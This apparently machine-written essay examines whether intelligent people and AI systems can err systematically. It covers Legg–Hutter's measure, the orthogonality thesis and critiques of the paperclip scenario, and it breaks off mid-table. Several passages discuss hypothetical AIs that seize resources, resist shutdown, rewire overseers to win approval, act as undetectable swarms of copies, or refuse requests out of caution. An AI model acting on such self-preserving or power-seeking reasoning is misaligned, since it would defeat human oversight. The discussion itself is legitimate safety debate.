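# Can an Intelligent System Be Systematically Stupid? What Counts as Smart in People and in AI

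## What "smart" and "stupid" can mean

Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have all asked, mostly in different terms, whether an intelligent system can repeatedly make the same grave mistakes. The question applies to people, such as a gifted investor who falls for one fraud after another, and now to machines too. New evidence on both sides appeared in November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. The same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

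The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Williams explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that knowing those places helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's own note on who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting in the full problem. From there, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." At one point the argument needed a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X over prime powers. Alpöge expected this step to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and he counts tens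 of such steps. So Claude supplied much of the invention, and a human chose at least part of the overall direction.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is in Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. In a separate check, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the results use only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic researchers and Claude posted a 76,000-line rewrite on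 25 November, which also passed.

Claude is a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers, or weights, that developers train to predict text. As the Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes it, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the actual word more probable. Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards the better attempts, and training makes similar behaviour more frequent. The score can come from people who compare answers or, for proofs and code, from an automatic check. An AI agent is a model inside a program that lets it act (run code, search the web, send messages), observe the result and choose the next step until the task is done. A benchmark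 is a fixed set of test items meant to measure one capability, such as the more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems in GSM-8K.

People disagree about what the proof shows about AI in general. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, takes it as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest mental work there is. Williams raises the possibility that the ability does not reach far beyond mathematics and code, in which case a model might solve the toughest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The error is understandable, since the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come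 in 2050. But when Claude reviewed its forecast, the biggest fault it found was that it had not considered that someone might be asking because the proof already existed, though one forecast is not enough to tell whether Claude makes this mistake regularly.

### Terms for ability

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. In modern philosophy, the word was nearly a synonym for reason, the human capacity to comprehend the regularities of the outer and inner worlds, according to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI research uses a later, scientific sense, in which intelligence is a set of cognitive functions that can be measured and modeled. The idea of an intelligent fool is close to a contradiction if intelligence means reason, but not strange if it means a set of measurable functions.

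*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), in its survey of ideas about alien minds, recounts how the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for a definition of intelligence that would apply to systems very unlike people. This report's default definition also applies to such systems. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. A program that plays chess better than anyone alive but does nothing else therefore has very little intelligence in this sense.

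Cognitive ability is a narrower concept, covering what IQ-type tests measure in people: reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed. In a 1904 paper, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one such task tend to do well on others. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich dates modern intelligence research from that paper. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that captures how far the scores rise and fall together. It describes how people differ from one another, and no one has located it as a component inside the head. A collection of machines need not show a similar dimension. The Yale Review notes that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but frequently fails to do so in current AI systems. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness.

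Rationality has two parts, one about belief and one about action. Beliefs are rational when they fit the evidence. In an example from Stanovich, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every real case but also wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones (0.05 × 999), so someone who tests positive has about a 1 in 51, or 2 percent, chance of being ill. The most common answer people give is 95 percent. An action is rational when it serves the person's goals, given what they believe. Suppose a patient knows that a positive result is probably false and wants to avoid needless surgery. If she books the operation without a second test, she is acting irrationally even though her belief is sound.

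Judgement is seeing what a situation calls for, including which goals are worth pursuing and which rule applies. It is harder to score than rationality because there is often no answer key. For example, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously punishing literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that would be fun and engaging. Cross-checking found no major errors in the scholarship. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course website with tests, and the next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it noticed none of them unprompted. Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model, the instructions or a difference in taste, and a single case probably can't settle that.

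Wisdom, in the ordinary sense, is good judgement about the most important questions, such as how to live, what is worth wanting, and what a society should risk. A surgeon can have excellent judgement in the operating theatre but very little wisdom.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. For most people money is instrumental. The difference affects what kind of criticism can land: one can show that an instrumental goal doesn't bring about the thing it was for, whereas that objection has no grip on a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a thought experiment that Williams retells, in which an AI agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. The hardware is the instrumental goal and the proof is the final one. (The actual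 proof required nothing of the sort.)

The story relies on describing an agent's intelligence separately from its goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to this in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). She considers it a fallacy to characterise intelligence "purely", without the limitations, biases, strategies and goals of a particular kind of agent. Human learning, for instance, depends on broad motives such as curiosity and on objectives such as cooperation. This is far from showing that an intelligent machine would refuse a terrible goal, but it is a reason to doubt that an agent's goals can be swapped without changing its intelligence.

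### Four kinds of failure

People call at least four different things stupid. Take a commuter who wants to be at her desk by nine.

Someone picks up the wrong keys one day, goes back for the right ones, and misses her train. A month later she waits on the wrong platform. These random slips have nothing in common, and knowing about one doesn't help predict the next.

Suppose instead that every morning she allows ten minutes for a fifteen-minute walk to the station. This is a patterned error. She is late by about the same amount each time, and anyone who watched her for a week could predict how late she will be next Monday. Stanovich discusses the textbook laboratory example, a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten, which would bring the total to $1.20. Their wrong answers cluster at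 ten cents, whereas careless arithmetic would produce a range of wrong answers.

Or she gives up on the train and drives. She leaves on time and drives well, but her route crosses a bridge that jams every weekday at half past eight. This is a strategic error. Her aim is sound and she carries out every step competently, but her plan is bad.

Finally, suppose she arrives at five to nine every day, and her job is to talk pensioners out of their savings over the telephone. Her neighbours may well call this a stupid or wicked way to live. Others find her aim terrible, but her plan is a good way to achieve it and doesn't defeat anything she wants.

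Systematic stupidity is a pattern of failure that defeats the agent's own aims and that the agent had the means to avoid. The slips don't qualify, because they have no pattern, and the telephone fraud doesn't, because it achieves what she wants. The walk to the station clearly qualifies, because she owns a watch and has months of missed trains to learn from. The drive was bad luck on the first morning, when she knew nothing about the bridge, but it qualifies once she has kept it up for weeks with traffic reports on her phone.

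Real cases are harder to sort because we have to know what the agent is trying to achieve. If the commuter took the telephone job to win her daughter's respect, and her daughter is appalled, then the job was an instrumental goal and it has failed. She chose a bad plan for a decent aim, which we could have mistaken for a terrible aim. The agent in Bostrom's story is similarly ambiguous. It gets its proof, so it has succeeded by its own standards, but the people who asked for the proof have lost everything they cared about. It is often unclear whether an AI system has any aims beyond the task a user set. In that case it is natural to judge the system by the task, as long as we say that we are doing so.

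It is also hard to check from outside whether a system had the means to do better. One sign that it did is that it gets the same thing right under a different prompt, or fixes the mistake quickly once someone points it out. By that test, Fable had the means to make a better Auden course from the start. Showing whether its failure to do so is part of a pattern would take many more cases.

### Four views of intelligence

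The main positions on whether intelligence rules out systematic stupidity are these:

- Intelligence is skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals happen to be. A very intelligent system would therefore make few lasting errors about means, and could still pursue something that people find absurd or monstrous.
- Intelligence includes understanding what goals are for, so a system that really grasped its situation would see that an absurd goal was absurd and drop it. A machine that dismantled the solar system for the sake of a theorem would, on this view, be displaying a lack of intelligence.
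- Intelligence and good judgement are separate capacities, and a person or machine can have a great deal of one and little of the other. Stanovich's word for the human condition is "dysrationalia", irrational thought and behaviour despite adequate intelligence.
- "Intelligence" names many abilities, and no single scale ranks people and machines together. A system can exceed people on some dimensions and fall short on others, so its success at one task may reveal little about its errors at the next.

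The dispute between these positions is partly about definitions. Someone who counts the choice of final goals as part of intelligence won't call Bostrom's agent intelligent, and someone who doesn't will, even if both expect it to behave in exactly the same way. But whether systems that understand more actually revise bad goals is a factual question.

The other differences are easier to test. If judgement is a separate capacity, people with high test scores should make many of the same reasoning errors as everyone else, and powerful AI systems should err in consistent ways. If intelligence is one broad skill at reaching goals, those errors should become less common as ability rises, even in work such as strategy, where feedback comes late or never. People who hold the many-abilities view expect no general answer and would want each kind of task tested separately. The positions also differ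 on whether a capable system can find its own mistakes before someone else points them out.

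## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

People who define intelligence as skill at achieving goals can easily account for a gifted investor who repeatedly falls for frauds. He is good at valuing companies but bad at judging people, and his overall results already include his losses to fraud. On their view, his repeated mistakes show the limits of his intelligence.

This definition is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on what is inside the head or the machine. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but they all turn some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by the work it does,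 which is predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen result. A stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, though each works only in a narrow domain.

This gives a reason to expect patterned errors to fade as a system improves, at least in its predictions. Developers score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A model that gives 99 percent probability to things that happen 80 percent of the time gets almost twice the average penalty it would get for giving 80 percent, so training reduces the overconfidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that more data and computing power may fix a prediction error automatically. They don't expect the same for steering, because two equally skilled generals can steer towards opposite results, and no scoring rule identifies the right one.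 The argument also covers only predictions that somebody scores. A model can practise predicting the next word billions of times, but it gets little feedback on whether a ten-year strategy worked.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the best-known mathematical version of the definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' definitions of intelligence and summarised what these had in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They quote a statement signed by 52 experts that mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter regard these abilities as causes of success, and would consider a machine that succeeded by other means just as intelligent, even if it looked up every answer in an impossibly large table.

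Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. The reward stands in for the goal. In an environment that describes chess, for instance, the agent gets its reward for winning.
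- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could work out and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over everything that might happen. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
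- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them all equally. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests already reward people for using this principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

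V is an expected reward, so a lucky outcome doesn't raise an agent's score. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live, but yes was still the intelligent answer given what the player knew.

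A toy case with only three environments shows what kind of failure the formula tolerates.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (K = 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second (K = 2) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Third (K = 3) | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A ranks higher, even though it always fails in the third environment and B does fairly well everywhere. So the definition allows an intelligent system to fail in a consistent pattern. If A had the means to succeed in the third environment, its failure there is systematic stupidity, even though A is still more intelligent than B.

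Under the formula, failure in more complex environments lowers an agent's score far less. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million, and a company or a war would surely take many more. An agent could fail there completely and lose almost nothing. The same weighting gives a very low score to a specialist such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess.

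A bad habit lowers an agent's score more if it does harm in many environments. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where climbing earns no reward and sliding down earns sixteen times the reward for resting at the bottom. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random move, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs. This short-sightedness does harm in a vast number of environments, including very simple ones, so an agent with a very high score can't have much of it.

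All of this depends on the weights, which are open to dispute. K depends on which basic computer runs the programs. If a different computer swapped the weights of the first and third environments, A's total would drop to 0.375 and B's would stay at 0.70. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of computer can reorder agents, but expect it to matter little among highly intelligent ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

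The formula is also hard to apply, because no one can compute K exactly. AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can build, gets the highest possible score, and even ordinary agents are hard to score. The formula is therefore better for working out what the definition implies than for ranking real systems. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

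### Errors that people can foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion about superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. They argue that people should not expect to foresee its mistakes. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another supplement to the book, they ask the reader to imagine playing chess against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who would probably win even if he started without a rook. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible opponent checks the board again to see what she missed.

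They call the general idea "relative efficiency". Alice is efficient relative to Bob, within some domain, if Bob can't predict any way in which her estimates are wrong or her plans fall short. For example, suppose aliens with thousands of years more science than we have estimated the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. They wouldn't get it exactly right, but it would be odd to predict that they will guess 10 percent too low because they forgot how light hydrogen is. If we can think of that correction, so can they. Errors in the prices of a busy stock market are similarly hard to predict, because people who can see that a share is underpriced will buy it until its price is no longer too low.

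This bears directly on systematic stupidity, since an observer who knows the pattern in an agent's errors can predict the next one. If the gap in ability is large enough in every domain, the conclusion follows almost by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a moderate gap isn't enough, because a slightly better chess player usually wins but still makes blunders that the weaker player correctly sees as blunders. A higher general score isn't enough either, since in the toy case A outranks B, but B can predict exactly where A will fail.

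Current AI systems are better than people in some domains and worse in others, so the argument doesn't apply to them in every domain. It would be foolish to expect an amateur to find a mistake in Claude's machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Mollick could see at a glance that Fable 5.2's version of the Auden course was joyless.

The inference also assumes that a system able to see a flaw will look for it. Yudkowsky and Soares make fun of the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant AI tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the air and dropping it. In late 2024 they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the villain had more effective options, and it produced a long list. This is decent evidence that even a fairly weak model can recognise a silly plan. But GPT-4o was criticising someone else's plan, and only because it was asked to. Fable improved its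 own course only after Mollick complained. Stock market traders get rich by looking for errors, which is why few obvious ones last. A superintelligence would need a similar habit of looking for flaws in its own plans. It probably would have one, since it's hard to see how a system could get so far ahead of people without it, but high ability in other respects doesn't guarantee it.

### Intelligence and power

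The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that a definition based on success measures the wrong thing. He recalls giving someone much the same definition as Legg and Hutter's. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concludes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

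Patel thinks that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, though Britain built a global empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who reports that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with how well nations do. (Some of the national correlation could exist because wealth raises IQ, since rich countries have better schools and healthier children.) So Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

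The Stalin problem predates Patel's post. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring an agent's effect on the world by how few possible outcomes were at least as good for the agent as the one it got. If only one in 1,024 was, the agent has exerted ten bits of optimization, because 2^10 is 1,024. One reader asked how this differed from wealth and power. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about much more than Einstein could, but no one would call him more intelligent.

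Yudkowsky's answer in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) was to divide what an agent achieves by the resources it uses. A better general can win with fewer troops, and when two sides are equally intelligent, the wealthier one usually wins. By this measure, Stalin's results count for less because he had the army, the party and the secret police. The economist Robin Hanson replied that simple division makes little sense because output depends on many inputs in different ways, and that the hard part is deciding which inputs to count as intelligence. Legg and Hutter reject a similar adjustment for computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

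Testing an agent in many situations deals with the problem better than division does. Legg and Hutter's formula puts the same agent into every environment in E, and in the great majority of them it would have no office, money or followers. The bank password and the post of general secretary would be worthless in nearly all of them. Stalin's skill at building alliances would help in some, but it wouldn't make him the best of all time at algebra or engine design. One of Patel's readers adds that history happened only once, and that other driven people could easily have ended up leading the Soviet Union. Patel is right that we can't infer someone's intelligence from their position, but this doesn't refute a definition that requires success from many starting points.

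The ability to achieve goals also depends on bodies and tools. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* points out that a person who loses her legs can achieve fewer goals but is no less intelligent. A fair comparison between two minds would therefore give them the same body and tools, which is hard to do in practice when comparing a person with a language model.

Patel's claim about AI doesn't depend on the definition, and it is harder to answer. Several readers replied that intelligence, like authority, contributes strongly to success. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Others said that a single human on the savannah isn't very powerful but a large group is, and that an AI system that can copy itself and share its memories is already a group. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's post also appeared, imagined thousands of near-identical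 copies pursuing one goal in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect.

Copying seems to remove much of the need for the human alliances that Patel emphasises. It does less to improve decisions, because near-identical copies tend to share blind spots. A thousand copies of agent A would all fail in the third environment, and none would be well placed to warn the others. In an organisation of different people, someone might at least disagree.

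*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) describes AI systems only moderately more capable than people that defeat humanity because humanity responds incompetently. If that is possible, a system could gain great power while still making errors that people can see.

### The incompetence gap

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name juggins, challenges the idea that errors disappear as ability grows. Juggins distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do things, and argues that an agent acquires know-how largely by trying things and failing. As the agent improves, it takes on harder tasks, and there is always a harder one. So there is always an incompetence gap between the hardest tasks it attempts and the hardest it can do reliably. Greater intelligence moves this gap to harder tasks but doesn't close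 it. A toddler's gap includes walking, and a surgeon's might include an operation that nobody has done before.

We can safely assume that there is always a harder task, and one can prove a version of this premise within Legg and Hutter's framework. For any agent that is a computer program with no randomness, someone can write an environment that runs a copy of the program, predicts its next action, and rewards only a different action. The agent gets no reward there, however intelligent it is, although some other agent would do well. The example is contrived and doesn't show how often a very capable system would fail at real tasks.

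Learning may not always need failure. A reader of the essay noted that schools and books exist so that people don't have to repeat the failures of others, and suspected that the facts already recorded contain a lot of unused know-how. Juggins agrees that facts reduce the number of failures but thinks they can't help with something radically new. Another reader expects mistakes almost to vanish at extreme levels of intelligence, because a system could simulate atoms, use the results to simulate molecules, and work upwards to cells, people and societies. It could then make its mistakes inside the simulation. Mathematics already has something similar, since a proof checker rejects a bad step without harm to anyone. But a simulation of a society is only useful if it resembles the real one, and the system would somehow have to check whether it does. The second reader also concedes that nobody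 could simulate a smarter superintelligence without in effect building it.

How much the gap matters depends on what the system is trying to do. One reader observed that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, and that such errors don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with people. Another suggested that a person might be able to solve the problems an AI would have to solve to threaten humanity, given a thousand years to think and a hundred attempts. Gwern similarly argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages in intelligence can bring outsized returns even when problems get steeply harder. These replies make a good case that a system can fail at its hardest tasks and still win against people, but they don't show that it would stop failing at those tasks.

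In reply to readers, Juggins says that people wouldn't be able to recognise a superintelligence's errors, and that its fallibility makes it more dangerous, because besides being able to beat us in any contest, it might kill everyone by accident while trying out very advanced physics. Juggins never claimed that people would have the upper hand. This is largely compatible with what Yudkowsky and Soares say, since a system can fail often at the limit of its abilities even if nobody could predict what will go wrong.

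Not every failure in the gap is stupid. An agent that fails a hundred low-stakes trials to learn something is using a sensible method. The physics accident would be a strategic error if the system could have known that it could not do the experiment reliably and that failure would be ruinous. Juggins suggests that a system aware of such risks might become cautious and refuse some requests. To do that, it would need to know roughly where its own gap begins.

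## Whether a truly intelligent system would reject an absurd goal

A system that knew the exact limits of its abilities could still devote those abilities to a worthless goal. The standard example is an AI programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes superintelligent and turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

The example illustrates what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a position on one axis doesn't determine the position on the other. The "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple system to represent. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström credits Bostrom with first formally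 stating the thesis in 2012. The thesis concerns whether such a machine is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

A second idea, instrumental convergence, explains the danger. A system will usually get closer to its final goal, whatever that is, by staying switched on, improving itself and acquiring resources. A very intelligent paperclip maker would therefore have a reason to do all three, and people would be in its way.

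A paperclip maker that succeeds isn't stupid by its own standards. Many critics think it must be stupid, though they disagree about what is wrong with the story.

### Too clever to be so foolish

In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls scenarios in which a powerful AI pursues an absurd goal self-refuting. They require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but wreaks havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. Pinker considers working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence. He says a robot would respond to "kill the light" by shooting the lamp only in a television comedy. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling a system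 that pursues paperclips and is oblivious to everything else "artificially stupid".

This is a strong objection to the scenario in which a machine misunderstands its instructions. It is much weaker if the machine understands them but has a different goal. Pinker himself writes earlier in the same extract that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", and that a designed AI could just as easily be a selfless altruist as a conqueror. This is close to the orthogonality thesis. If that thesis is right, ignoring every goal except making paperclips isn't in itself a lack of intelligence. Pinker's remaining argument is that engineers would give a machine several goals, test it and keep adjusting it.

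Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, goes further and argues that the design itself is incoherent. The nanny is an AI whose makers told it to maximise human happiness, so it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore thinks people who tell such stories imagine a machine that stores knowledge as explicit statements, draws conclusions by logic, and has a goal written in the same form. They also assume it treats its conclusions as final, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Such a machine can conclude that something is 70 percent likely, but it can't check whether the reasoning behind that figure was faulty.

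A superintelligent machine would, however, know many of its own weaknesses. Its abstract concepts have blurry edges, its information goes out of date, and it has to cut searches short because computing time is finite. The story works only if the machine says it doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is a perfect example of faulty reasoning. A machine that knows it is fallible but acts as if it weren't contains a contradiction. Loosemore argues that such an intelligent machine would notice this and redesign itself to take as much context as possible into account, which would make it safe.

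Loosemore calls the resulting kind of mind a swarm relaxation intelligence. Many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints fairly well, and there is no single goal statement whose wording could make the whole system fail. He argued that about seven billion humans were working examples of this design, while no general-purpose machine of the logical kind existed. His view of which design would work has aged well, since today's leading models are neural networks, which he considered much closer to swarm relaxation.

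### Knowing and caring

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that the machine knows what its makers want but isn't motivated by it. A chess player understands that her opponent wants to win, and nobody would say she refuses to help because she fails to understand this.

Telling the machine to do what its makers mean is difficult because they have to give it a goal while it is still too weak to understand them fully. Even "once you can work out what we want, want that" is an instruction they would have to convey using criteria that might be slightly off. By the time the system understands what they meant, it already has a goal, and it will use its new understanding to pursue that goal.

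The timing problem looks less severe for language models. They learn to predict human text, which gives them a fair grasp of what people mean before developers train them to carry out long tasks. But developers still have to make a model act on that understanding, and their scoring rules only roughly match what they want.

Loosemore would add a check on the machine's plans. Yudkowsky had thought such a check an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that has to ask before acting shouldn't be rewiring anyone before it asks. He seems to have in mind a rule to ask first and obey the answer, which forbids the rewiring, while Yudkowsky seems to have in mind a rule to maximise approval, which the rewiring would satisfy.

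Loosemore relies on a convenient meaning of "intelligence", and his argument may succeed only because of it. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed keeping everyone happy in bottles, and he accuses Legg and Hutter of trying to do away with the ordinary sense of "intelligence". We can test whether his argument depends on the word by calling the machine merely powerful instead, meaning that it predicts events well and gets the results it aims at, even when people try to stop it.

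Loosemore's argument is partly right. A machine that could never doubt its conclusions would make a lot of bad predictions and lose to one that could, so any very powerful machine can probably doubt itself. But doubt helps only where the evidence bears on the question. If the machine's goal is to do what its makers intend, their protest is about the best evidence it could have that its plan is wrong, and ignoring it would be a blunder. If its goal is to maximise dopamine in human brains, the protest isn't evidence about dopamine, so the machine can admit to every weakness on Loosemore's list, check its calculations again, and carry on. Loosemore can conclude that this second machine would also make itself safe only by assuming that nothing counts as intelligent unless human intentions guide it, which makes that part of his argument true by definition.

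Loosemore's argument is strongest when the goal contains a word such as "happiness", because the machine has to interpret the word and what its makers meant is obviously relevant. But a trained system's goal may contain no such word. In an exchange that Loosemore recounts, Yudkowsky imagined a network that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people, and an AI that then filled the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. It surely could, but that ability wouldn't lower the score if the network that scores outcomes gives smileys top marks.

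### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a different objection in 2021. As Häggström reports, they set out the argument for existential risk from AI roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

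Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. The claim about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, which covers every relevant kind of thinking that people do. The claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has, which Aristotle called cleverness and distinguished from practical wisdom. Since people reason about ethics, a machine that greatly exceeded us at everything would exceed us at that too, realise that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips, and change its goal. Müller and Cannon tentatively conclude that no single meaning makes both premises true.

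Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily imagine it concluding that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it should never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. If it can work out what is relevant to winning, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it can't see the relevance of reflecting on its goals.

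Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of a mental ability that doesn't serve some goal. The machine can consider whether keeping promises is better without accepting that it is, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to accept a false claim. If "better" means "more Go games won", keeping a promise isn't better, other things being equal. If it means "less suffering" or "fewer breaches of the Ten Commandments", the machine may well agree that killing everyone would be worse and still pursue its goal of winning at Go.

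Häggström also explains why reflection might not change the goal. To compare paperclips with, say, preserving ecosystems, the machine needs a standard, and the standard it has is paperclips. So it works out which goal would lead to more paperclips, and that will nearly always be its present one. In one exception he describes, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine agrees immediately because switching goals leads to more paperclips.

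This argument is persuasive for a machine with one explicit goal by which it judges everything. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more and abandon its goal. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up" all along. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because whether a machine can have such a stable goal is part of the dispute. People don't obviously have one. Häggström attributes our search for the meaning of life to confusion about what we want, but a language model's varied training could give it equally mixed goals. Reflection might well change such a system by settling conflicts between its existing goals.

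He would also be wrong if three disputed claims about ethics were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. The last claim looks especially doubtful, since plenty of intelligent people have done things they believed were wrong. Acting on the moral truth might also be bad for us. If only pleasure mattered, a superintelligence might have a duty to replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

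The critics therefore reject different steps in the paperclip story.

| Step | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| People give great power to a machine without testing it properly. | Pinker |
| The machine has one overriding goal, which isn't what its makers had in mind. | Pinker, who expects engineers to balance many goals; Loosemore, who thinks that such designs don't work |
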